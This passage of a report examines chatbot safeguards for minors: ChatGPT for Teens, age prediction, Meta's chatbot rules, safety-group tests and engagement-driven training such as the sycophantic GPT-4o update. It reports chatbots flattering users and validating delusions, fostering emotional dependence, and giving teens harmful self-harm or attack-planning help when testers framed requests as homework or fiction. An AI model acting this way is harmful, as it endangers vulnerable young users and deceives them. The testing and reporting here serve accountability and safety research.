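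On 18 August 2026 OpenAI gathered these measures into a separate version of its chatbot, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software classifies as under 18. Under the version's rules, ChatGPT should not engage in romantic role-play, use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The chatbot also suggests breaks and repeatedly identifies itself as an AI. Parents with linked accounts can now get alerts related to eating disorders. OpenAI has also begun publishing the results of its own tests of how new models answer teenagers on sensitive subjects.

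OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens is mostly about homework and presents the product as a way to learn, with protections attached. But ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) connected the announcement to a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. The announcement came out on the day Meta's trial opened in Oakland. That may be a coincidence, since companies choose launch dates for many reasons and the American school year was about to begin.

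### How age prediction works, and what happens when it errs

OpenAI started using age prediction on 20 January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is probably under 18 from how they use their account, without identifying them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. None of these proves much alone, since a night nurse and a teenager on holiday may both be awake at three in the morning. The model combines the signals and, if it predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT automatically restricts material such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

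OpenAI has to decide how much evidence its software needs before treating a user as a minor. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers. If the software identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 adults, it will put 135 people in the teenage version, a third of them adults. If a lower threshold identified 97 teenagers but flagged 12 percent of adults, it would put seven more teenagers and 63 more adults in that version. OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it is unsure, but its January announcement gave no error rates. Meta's 2026 settlement sets numerical limits on how many teenagers it may mistake for adults.

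When ChatGPT's age-prediction software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses access to some material and can get it back by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI promised in January that this would always be fast and simple, but its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a fault that made the phone app offer the check to people whose accounts weren't eligible.

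Mistaking a minor for an adult is worse than the reverse. It is also harder to notice, because a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to complain. Parents can correct the software's error by linking accounts, but only if they know the tool exists. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have no history.

OpenAI introduced age prediction almost 28 months after the Italian regulator's deadline for it to start verifying ages. The Raine lawsuit came after that deadline, so it can't explain why OpenAI first considered age checks, though it may well explain why the company finally built them. YouTube had also shown how to do it when it began estimating American users' ages from their behaviour in August 2025, a month before OpenAI announced its plan.

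Companies also had a commercial reason to identify minors, because doing so lets them relax the rules for everyone else. OpenAI said in its January announcement that age prediction lets it "treat adults like adults", and Altman had said in October 2025 that the company would use age checks to allow erotica for verified adults. Age prediction thus replaces the cautious version for everyone that he had described to the Senate in 2023, and children whom the software misses could have less protection than before.

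### Meta's rules for its own chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The guidelines ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. They listed engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations as acceptable. They also allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

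Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and it removed them after questions from Reuters. The company had had four months' warning of problems with its chatbots, because The Wall Street Journal reported in April that they would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors.

On 29 August, two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversation with them. It also limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Meta was continually learning how young people used these tools. In October, Meta announced that parents would be able to block their teenagers from chatting with some or all AI characters, and see summaries of the topics their teenagers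 discussed. Nolan reported that the controls would start in early 2026 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

On 23 January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and those Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. Meta said parents had asked for more insight and control. New Mexico's case against the company was due to go to trial within days.

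Internal Meta messages that the state filed in that case became public on 26 January. According to Reuters, they showed child safety staff objecting in early 2024 to chatbots designed for romantic role-play, including characters presented as under 18. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted looser restrictions than staff had proposed, and when staff pushed for parental controls over the chatbots, managers told them he had decided against it. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, and said the record showed Zuckerberg had wanted to keep sexually explicit chatbots away from younger users. The messages are other people's accounts of Zuckerberg's views, so they do not prove what he thought.

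If those accounts are accurate, however, people at Meta proposed in 2024 the protections that the company announced in October 2025. They had worked on child safety at a social media company, and they argued for protections before any public scandal over its chatbots. This is nearly conclusive evidence that staff had learned from social media harms and that the company overruled them. It also undermines the idea that chatbot makers failed to protect children mainly through inexperience. Since the New Mexico ruling of August 2026, Meta no longer has a choice in the matter in that state.

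### Google, xAI and Anthropic

In 2025, Google began opening Gemini, the successor to Bard, to children under 13 whose accounts were supervised through Family Link, its existing parental control tool. Google notified parents, who could switch Gemini off. The privacy law COPPA requires parental consent at that age, so Google could hardly have launched without such controls, but it had them ready on the first day because it had built them years earlier for its other services. This is a fairly direct transfer of practice from one kind of product to another, though it is odd that a lesson about protecting children resulted in giving chatbots to younger ones.

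xAI went the other way. In July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued Character.AI, it added a flirtatious animated companion called Ani to Grok. Apple's app store then rated the Grok app as suitable from the age of 12. By that date a company didn't need to know anything about Instagram to see the danger, because the most prominent lawsuit in its own industry was about a 14-year-old and a romantic chatbot.

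Anthropic has limited Claude to adults since the chatbot's launch, before any of these lawsuits, whereas nearly all the protections at Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta came after them. In December 2025 Anthropic said that it flagged accounts whose users described themselves as minors, closed those it confirmed, and was developing software to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Since 2024 it has also let other businesses build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. The timing of the adults-only rule is consistent with a lesson learned from social media, but Anthropic gave up little by adopting the rule and has not attributed it to social media.

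### Were the protections already on the way?

The table gives the main changes at the three companies that had the most to repair.

| Date | Safeguard | Trigger | Sign of earlier work | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Character.AI promises a changed model for minors and hourly notices | Garcia's suit, one day before | Safety hires; self-harm pop-up | No |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI's separate teenage model | Texas suit, three days before | Promised in November | No |
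| 29 August 2025 | Meta restricts what chatbots say to teenagers | Reuters report, 15 days before | Limits on sexual role-play after the April report | No |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI's parental controls | Raine suit, 34 days before | OpenAI says work was under way | No |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, news reports, FTC inquiry | Teenage model; time notices | No, though senators had proposed it |
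| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI's principles for under-18s | Seven new suits in November | Plans for teenagers announced in September | Partly, by a California law effective in January |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI's age prediction | Raine suit, almost five months before | Italian demand in 2023; plan in September 2025 | Not in the United States |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta suspends AI characters for teenagers | New Mexico trial about to start | Parental block announced in October | No |
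| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Continuing lawsuits | Built on the earlier measures | Partly, by the same California law |

OpenAI's claim that work was already under way is plausible. It released linked accounts and distress alerts for hundreds of millions of users only 34 days after the Raines sued, so it had probably done some of the work before then. But its statement covered all its work on users in distress, and no public document from before the lawsuit announces parental controls. Most likely the project had no release date until the lawsuit led OpenAI to set one. An internal schedule from July 2025 would show whether this is right, and the families' lawyers may obtain one.

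Few of these changes were required by law when companies introduced them. The California law requires companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. ChatGPT for Teens gives both reminders, but ChatGPT had suggested breaks in long sessions since early August 2025, before the law passed. Fear of future laws is harder to rule out as a motive. Character.AI cited regulators' questions, and from September 2025 the FTC was investigating every company in the table.

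The companies rarely cited social media as a reason for adding protections for minors. They mentioned parents, regulators, doctors and research on child development. OpenAI came closest to citing social media on the day the Raine suit was filed, when it wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by "time spent or clicks". People associate those measures with social media, but OpenAI mentioned them to describe how it differed, much as Altman had before the Senate.

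The chatbot protections closely resemble Instagram's, which by September 2024 included supervision by invitation, quiet hours, break reminders and a teenage version that applied automatically. OpenAI released some of these in a similar order, starting with parental tools that families had to set up and later placing suspected teenagers in the teenage version automatically. This took OpenAI under four months and Instagram two and a half years, although ChatGPT already gave extra protections to users who said they were under 18. The resemblance suggests that chatbot companies took the designs from social media and that lawsuits determined when they introduced them.

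Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI also gave OpenAI a more recent warning than anything on Instagram. It was national news in October 2024, less than six months before Adam Raine died and ten months before his parents sued. It described a teenager who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot without any adult knowing. Character.AI sold role-play and ChatGPT was a general assistant, but OpenAI's staff had seen people confide in the company's own model through Replika as early as 2020. Parents still had no way to supervise a teenager's ChatGPT account when the Raines sued.

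## Do the protections for minors work?

Most American teenagers now use chatbots. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey put the share at 64 percent, compared with about half of adults, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a product test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, cites another survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot and 40 percent mentioned ChatGPT, far more than named any other.

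Schoolwork is one of teenagers' main uses of chatbots. In Pew's survey, 54 percent had used a chatbot for it, and 12 percent had sought emotional support or advice from one. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* quotes much higher figures for companionship from Common Sense Media: 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI as a companion, 52 percent of them at least a few times a month. But Consumer Reports noted that only about one in three had relied on a companion for social interaction and relationships. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since "companion" can cover joking with a character as well as confiding in one. Even 12 percent is about 2.5 million American teenagers, so a fault that appears in a small share of sensitive conversations can still affect thousands.

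### Does ChatGPT still give harmful answers?

The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate published the best-known early test of these protections in August 2025. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds whose problems were self-harm, an eating disorder, and drink and drugs. ChatGPT usually gave warnings and often mentioned a crisis line, but then supplied dangerous material anyway, including suicide notes from a fictional girl to her family. When it refused, the researchers could easily get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

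The researchers also sent each of their 60 prompts to the model 20 times, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, or 53 percent, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. This figure is weaker evidence about teenagers than it may seem, because the researchers collected the replies through the connection that software developers use, not through a teenager's account. That may have made little difference at the time, since ChatGPT did not appear to adjust its answers to the birth date when the researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked about alcohol.

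Tests have given conflicting results on whether GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that same month, was safer. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians had found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But in the nonprofit's own comparison, presented in slides on the website Better Internet for Kids (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53 percent of prompts and GPT-4o to 43 percent. Both results could be right, since OpenAI graded a later version of GPT-5 and used its own definition of a bad answer.

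A third group found improvement, but only in short conversations. Researchers at Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, using teenage accounts where the companies offered them. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the companies had significantly improved the chatbots' responses to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. Performance fell sharply in longer conversations, where symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots missed hints of psychosis, mania or eating disorders, offered medical or lifestyle explanations, and kept giving general advice when the teenager needed urgent help.

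The Center for Countering Digital Hate (now the Center for Countering Digital Harm) tested ChatGPT again from 13 to 16 October 2026. Brinsa describes the design most fully in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers opened four free accounts as 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They asked the same 30 questions on each account, each in a new conversation, and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 percent. They then continued each of the other 71 conversations for up to 20 more minutes, often saying the request was for homework or fiction. Another 49 of these produced harmful answers, bringing the total to 98, or 82 percent.

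The Youth AI Safety Institute had finished testing the same product two weeks earlier, with different results. It found that ChatGPT generally did not provide restrictive eating plans or methods of self-harm. ChatGPT also refused explicit sexual role-play, though it played along when a tester spoke to it like a jealous partner.

The two groups counted harm differently. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the nonprofit marked an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even beside a warning and a crisis line. This rule is defensible because a teenager can ignore the warning and use the rest. The groups also asked different questions. The nonprofit's 82 percent describes what a determined teenager could get out of ChatGPT, not how often an ordinary one receives a dangerous answer, though teenagers are often determined. OpenAI said it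 was reviewing the findings and objected that the nonprofit did not apply its method consistently across AI products.

In March 2026, the nonprofit had worked with CNN to test ten chatbots. Researchers posing as 13-year-olds asked for help planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten assisted, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in virtually every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Claude did best, refusing once it had detected violent intent. Since a popular chatbot could refuse these requests, technical limits can't explain why others helped. Meta also had experience with teenage users, so inexperience can't explain its result.

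### Crisis help and emotional dependence

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and again afterwards with the same prompts, running more than 4,000 in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis hotline or a referral to medical help. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on parent-linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

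| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline or any medical referral | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Replies on some topics changed more than the averages suggest. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63 percent of replies about depression before the launch and 3 percent after it. The share fell from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 percent for drug and alcohol use. Replies became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. Even so, the psychiatrists considered much of the advice clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help one supposed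 13-year-old hide an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

OpenAI disputed the results, saying that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline displays to under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings may be true. The Institute measured how often the same prompts produced a hotline, whereas total displays can also increase because more teenagers are using ChatGPT or raising painful subjects. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not have caused the decline.

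The clearest gap between a written rule and ChatGPT's behaviour concerned emotional dependence. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT should not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and the chatbot itself before and after the launch, and most of the answers were functionally identical. In both rounds, when a tester said friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me". ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risky relationship with another person, but rarely when the relationship was with ChatGPT itself.

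Break reminders were also rare. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* promises teenagers more frequent reminders during extended use, but the Institute's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. No reminder appeared in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so ChatGPT seems to measure the length of a conversation rather than the time a teenager has spent using it.

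### Do parents get a warning?

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to alert the parent.

The Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and had testers talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Four alerts arrived in the Institute's longer tests, which lasted weeks. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch each came within an hour. The Institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one conversation was.

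OpenAI's other explanation, which it gave to ABC News, was that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI added this to its help page only after seeing a draft of the Institute's findings, so a parent would not have known about the delay at the time. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for more.

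The October test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm helps to separate these explanations, because its researchers waited at least a day after linking each account. The British and Irish parent accounts received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had received none when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test ended. So alerts don't always require the weeks of history that the Institute suspected they did, and a delay in linking can't explain every missing alert. Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the American and Canadian conversations or the reviewers decided not to send an alert.

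Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. If they were a random sample of linked accounts, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The parents received three warnings, all about suicide and self-harm. None mentioned eating disorders, although OpenAI had promised such alerts in August and the Institute found that they began on 10 September.

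A faster system is possible. The Institute says that in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But more alerts would not always be better. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might have endangered a real girl in her situation. Neither group measured false alarms, which could also lead teenagers to discuss their problems on an account their parents don't know about.

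### Can ChatGPT spot a child who claims to be an adult?

To test age prediction, the Institute's researchers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. Some told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved an account to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

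OpenAI told Fried that its software can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age and is designed to use several signals. The test may therefore have stopped halfway through that period. It makes sense not to rely on one statement, because an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or while asking a question for a child. OpenAI said these users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

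That reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October 2025 promise to use the under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age. A week-old account whose owner has said she is 13 seems to be such a case. A test of a few accounts is too small to produce an error rate that can be compared with the limits in Meta's settlement.

### The limits of pretending to be 13

In all these tests, adults posed as children. That spares real teenagers from harm, but adults choose what to ask and may write differently. The nonprofit's October test also began a new chat for each question, so it could not detect the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI had admitted happens over hundreds of messages. The danger may be lower than the test's figures suggest for a teenager who asks one careless question, and higher for one who confides in ChatGPT every night.

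Most of the tests also don't compare the results with what teenagers would do otherwise. Teenagers could find much of the information ChatGPT supplied with an ordinary search engine. Imran Ahmed, who heads the nonprofit, argues that a chatbot is worse because it turns the information into a personal plan and users see it as a trusted companion. That is plausible, but his group's 2025 test did not measure it.

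Results also go out of date quickly. The August 2025 findings concerned a model that OpenAI replaced within days, and users may not all have the same version at once. During one of the Institute's simulated crisis conversations, about hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted with an A/B test, telling the tester they were giving feedback on a new version and asking which of two answers was better.

The testers have their own interests. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, although its rating of "unacceptable risk" was unfavorable to OpenAI. The Center for Countering Digital Harm campaigns for stricter rules, and its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

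Academic research doesn't establish whether the protections work. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that researchers had built few of the safeguards they proposed and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. The review also cites a study in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80 percent of simulated teenage crises.

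OpenAI could produce much better evidence. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for some weeks otherwise similar teenagers had different versions. If it had chosen at random who got the new version first, it could have compared the two groups' late-night use, repeated conversations about self-harm and contact with crisis services. Companies routinely make such comparisons to learn whether a feature brings people back.

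### The same faults as Instagram?

In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with academic researchers and child safety groups. They had used test accounts to try 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. Eight worked as Meta described, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said the findings misrepresented its work, and that teenagers in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

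Two months later the Family Online Safety Institute, another nonprofit, tested ChatGPT's first parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. It found the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. That description would largely fit Béjar's account of Instagram too. The 2026 tests show how much these problems persisted in ChatGPT.

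| ChatGPT safeguard | Who switches it on | What testers found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive content | OpenAI, and the teenager can't switch them off | Refused explicit sexual role-play; continued some violent scenes after saying it would not |
| Age prediction | OpenAI | No account moved to the teenage version in seven days |
| Break reminders | OpenAI | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
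| Safety alerts | A parent and teenager who link accounts | Unreliable on new accounts |
| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT won't open | A parent or the teenager | Worked until the teenager changed the device's time zone |
| Study Hours, when new chats give hints before answers | A parent or the teenager | Ended when the teenager deleted a prefix from the message |

OpenAI has better defaults for teenagers than early Instagram did. It applies its content limits to every user it knows to be a teenager, which Instagram did not do until it introduced Teen Accounts. The limits on sexual role-play also worked in testing, which suggests that companies can make a safeguard effective by building it into the model's replies rather than leaving it to a setting.

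Teenagers can also evade the protections, which is a more familiar weakness. OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally lets them leave Study Hours, because education experts and teenagers had advised it to make the feature flexible. That is reasonable for homework, but it doesn't explain why a teenager can also leave Quiet Hours in a few seconds, when a parent might have set them to make sure a child sleeps. A teenager who registers as an adult avoids all of these controls, at least until age prediction identifies them as a minor.

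Relying on parents is the social media fault that OpenAI has most clearly repeated. Common Sense Media observed in 2025 that parental controls help only when parents know they exist, take the time to link accounts and get the teenager's consent. Instagram's supervision tools had the same problem. Teenagers on ChatGPT can also unlink a parent's account at any time, which stops the safety alerts.

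## Did chatbot makers avoid designing for engagement?

Chatbot makers mostly did not avoid designing for engagement. At least one companion app openly trained its chatbot to keep people talking and coming back. OpenAI's chief executive told the Senate in 2023 that the company tried not to maximise engagement. In April 2025, it released an update that did well on return visits, although its own testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days and later made ChatGPT less flattering, but by October it had a target for raising daily use.

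### How a chatbot can do it without a feed

Instagram's software ranks posts that other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes each reply itself. But the company still decides what kind of reply the chatbot tends to write, and it can easily favour engagement without meaning to.

Training is one way a chatbot can be designed for engagement. Developers score sample replies to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and this scoring also shapes its tone. Engineers call the score the reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

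Users show which replies they like by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. ChatGPT offered side-by-side choices millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its GPT-4o model on the results, according to passages the blogger ziyunli quotes from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Early versions trained heavily in this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users liked GPT-4o, though, and engineers kept using the method for later updates even after some staff warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

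The trouble with likes is that people enjoy agreement. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, and a little arithmetic shows how it can creep in. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for likes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Let the reward be

reward = quality + w × likes,

where w is the weight the engineers give to likes. The flattering reply wins when 0.6 + 0.9w is greater than 0.8 + 0.5w, which happens once w exceeds 0.5.

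| Weight on likes (w) | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Suppose three teams each make an improvement that happens to add 0.2 to the weight. The candid reply stays ahead with any one or two of these changes, but all three together put flattery ahead. Training then pushes the model towards flattery on every prompt with the same trade-off. Nobody intended this, and a team that tested only its own change would have found nothing wrong.

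A/B tests are a second way to design for engagement. Social media companies used them to choose between versions of a feed, keeping the one that brought the most people back. Engineers can choose between finished versions of a model in the same way, and the method works just as well for choosing a chatbot's personality.

Memory and warmth make a chatbot more useful but also harder to leave, as when it remembers a user's divorce and asks how the week went. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had over the years turned the chatbot from a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend. When outside testers tried a more human-sounding voice in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often and, at the end, told it "I'll miss you".

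### Chai trains for return visits

Chai is an app on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Chai's researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a full account of how to make such a chatbot more engaging. They adapted a method that OpenAI had developed to make models more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI had paid people to judge which replies were better, but Chai saved that expense by treating users' behaviour as the judgement.

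The researchers took 50 million conversation extracts and labelled each chatbot reply as good if the user kept talking, or if the user did not press the button that asks for a different answer. They trained a small model to predict these labels. The chatbot then generated four replies to every message, and the user saw only the one the small model scored highest.

They then ran a thirty-day A/B test on new users. The table gives the change compared with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

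| What the scoring model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 users in a thousand would otherwise have come back on day 30, about 130 would with the best version. The underlying chatbot was the same in every group, so the increase came from choosing among its drafts.

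In the middle row, avoiding replies that users rejected brought many more people back but barely lengthened their conversations, which is roughly what an ordinary improvement in quality would do. Some of Chai's gain in retention may therefore have come from a better product. But Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and return visits, none of which would have shown whether a user was lonelier or sleeping less. They also described engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimise. They published the method eighteen months after the Facebook disclosures, presenting it as good engineering and including the data so that others could build on it.

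### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also moved toward designing for engagement, though less directly. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the team under Nick Turley, who was overseeing the next update.

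An earlier warning had come in March, when Sam Altman and other executives received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded some to colleagues and asked them to look into it.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried those on a small share of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

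OpenAI also had people talk to each new model before release, in what it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In its own, milder account, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassment a week after it happened, and a company looks better if it missed a problem than if it overruled the people who found it. In both accounts, though, OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

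OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that it praised them as geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

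By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on 2 May, the company said that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changes involving memory and fresher information had each looked beneficial, but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also admitted that none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and a researcher had described the risk in 2021. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote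 that the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

The rollback solved less than it seemed to. OpenAI told users they now had a version with more balanced behaviour. That version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, two weeks before the withdrawn update, HH, came out, so HH can't explain what ChatGPT told him.

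Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway. But several involved the behaviour that the testers had disliked. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that his mathematical formula would break the internet.

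In OpenAI's defence, every finalist had done well on intelligence and safety before the company chose HH for its popularity, including how often users returned. But the safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, so they could not detect a model that was bad for well-meaning users.

The speed of the withdrawal is also less reassuring than it looks. HH was withdrawn after four days because its flattery was ridiculous and people posted it online. A version that brought users back slightly more often without drawing ridicule would probably have stayed, as GG in effect did.

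### What heavy use does to people

On 21 March 2025, before it released HH, OpenAI published relevant evidence from two studies with the MIT Media Lab, which it summarised in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as pet names or requests for comfort, without anyone reading them. They also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 of them from a group of especially heavy users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers also followed the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users over time. Most of these users almost never triggered any given measure of emotional content, but a small number did so in more than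 half of their conversations. An average across all users would barely reflect this small group.

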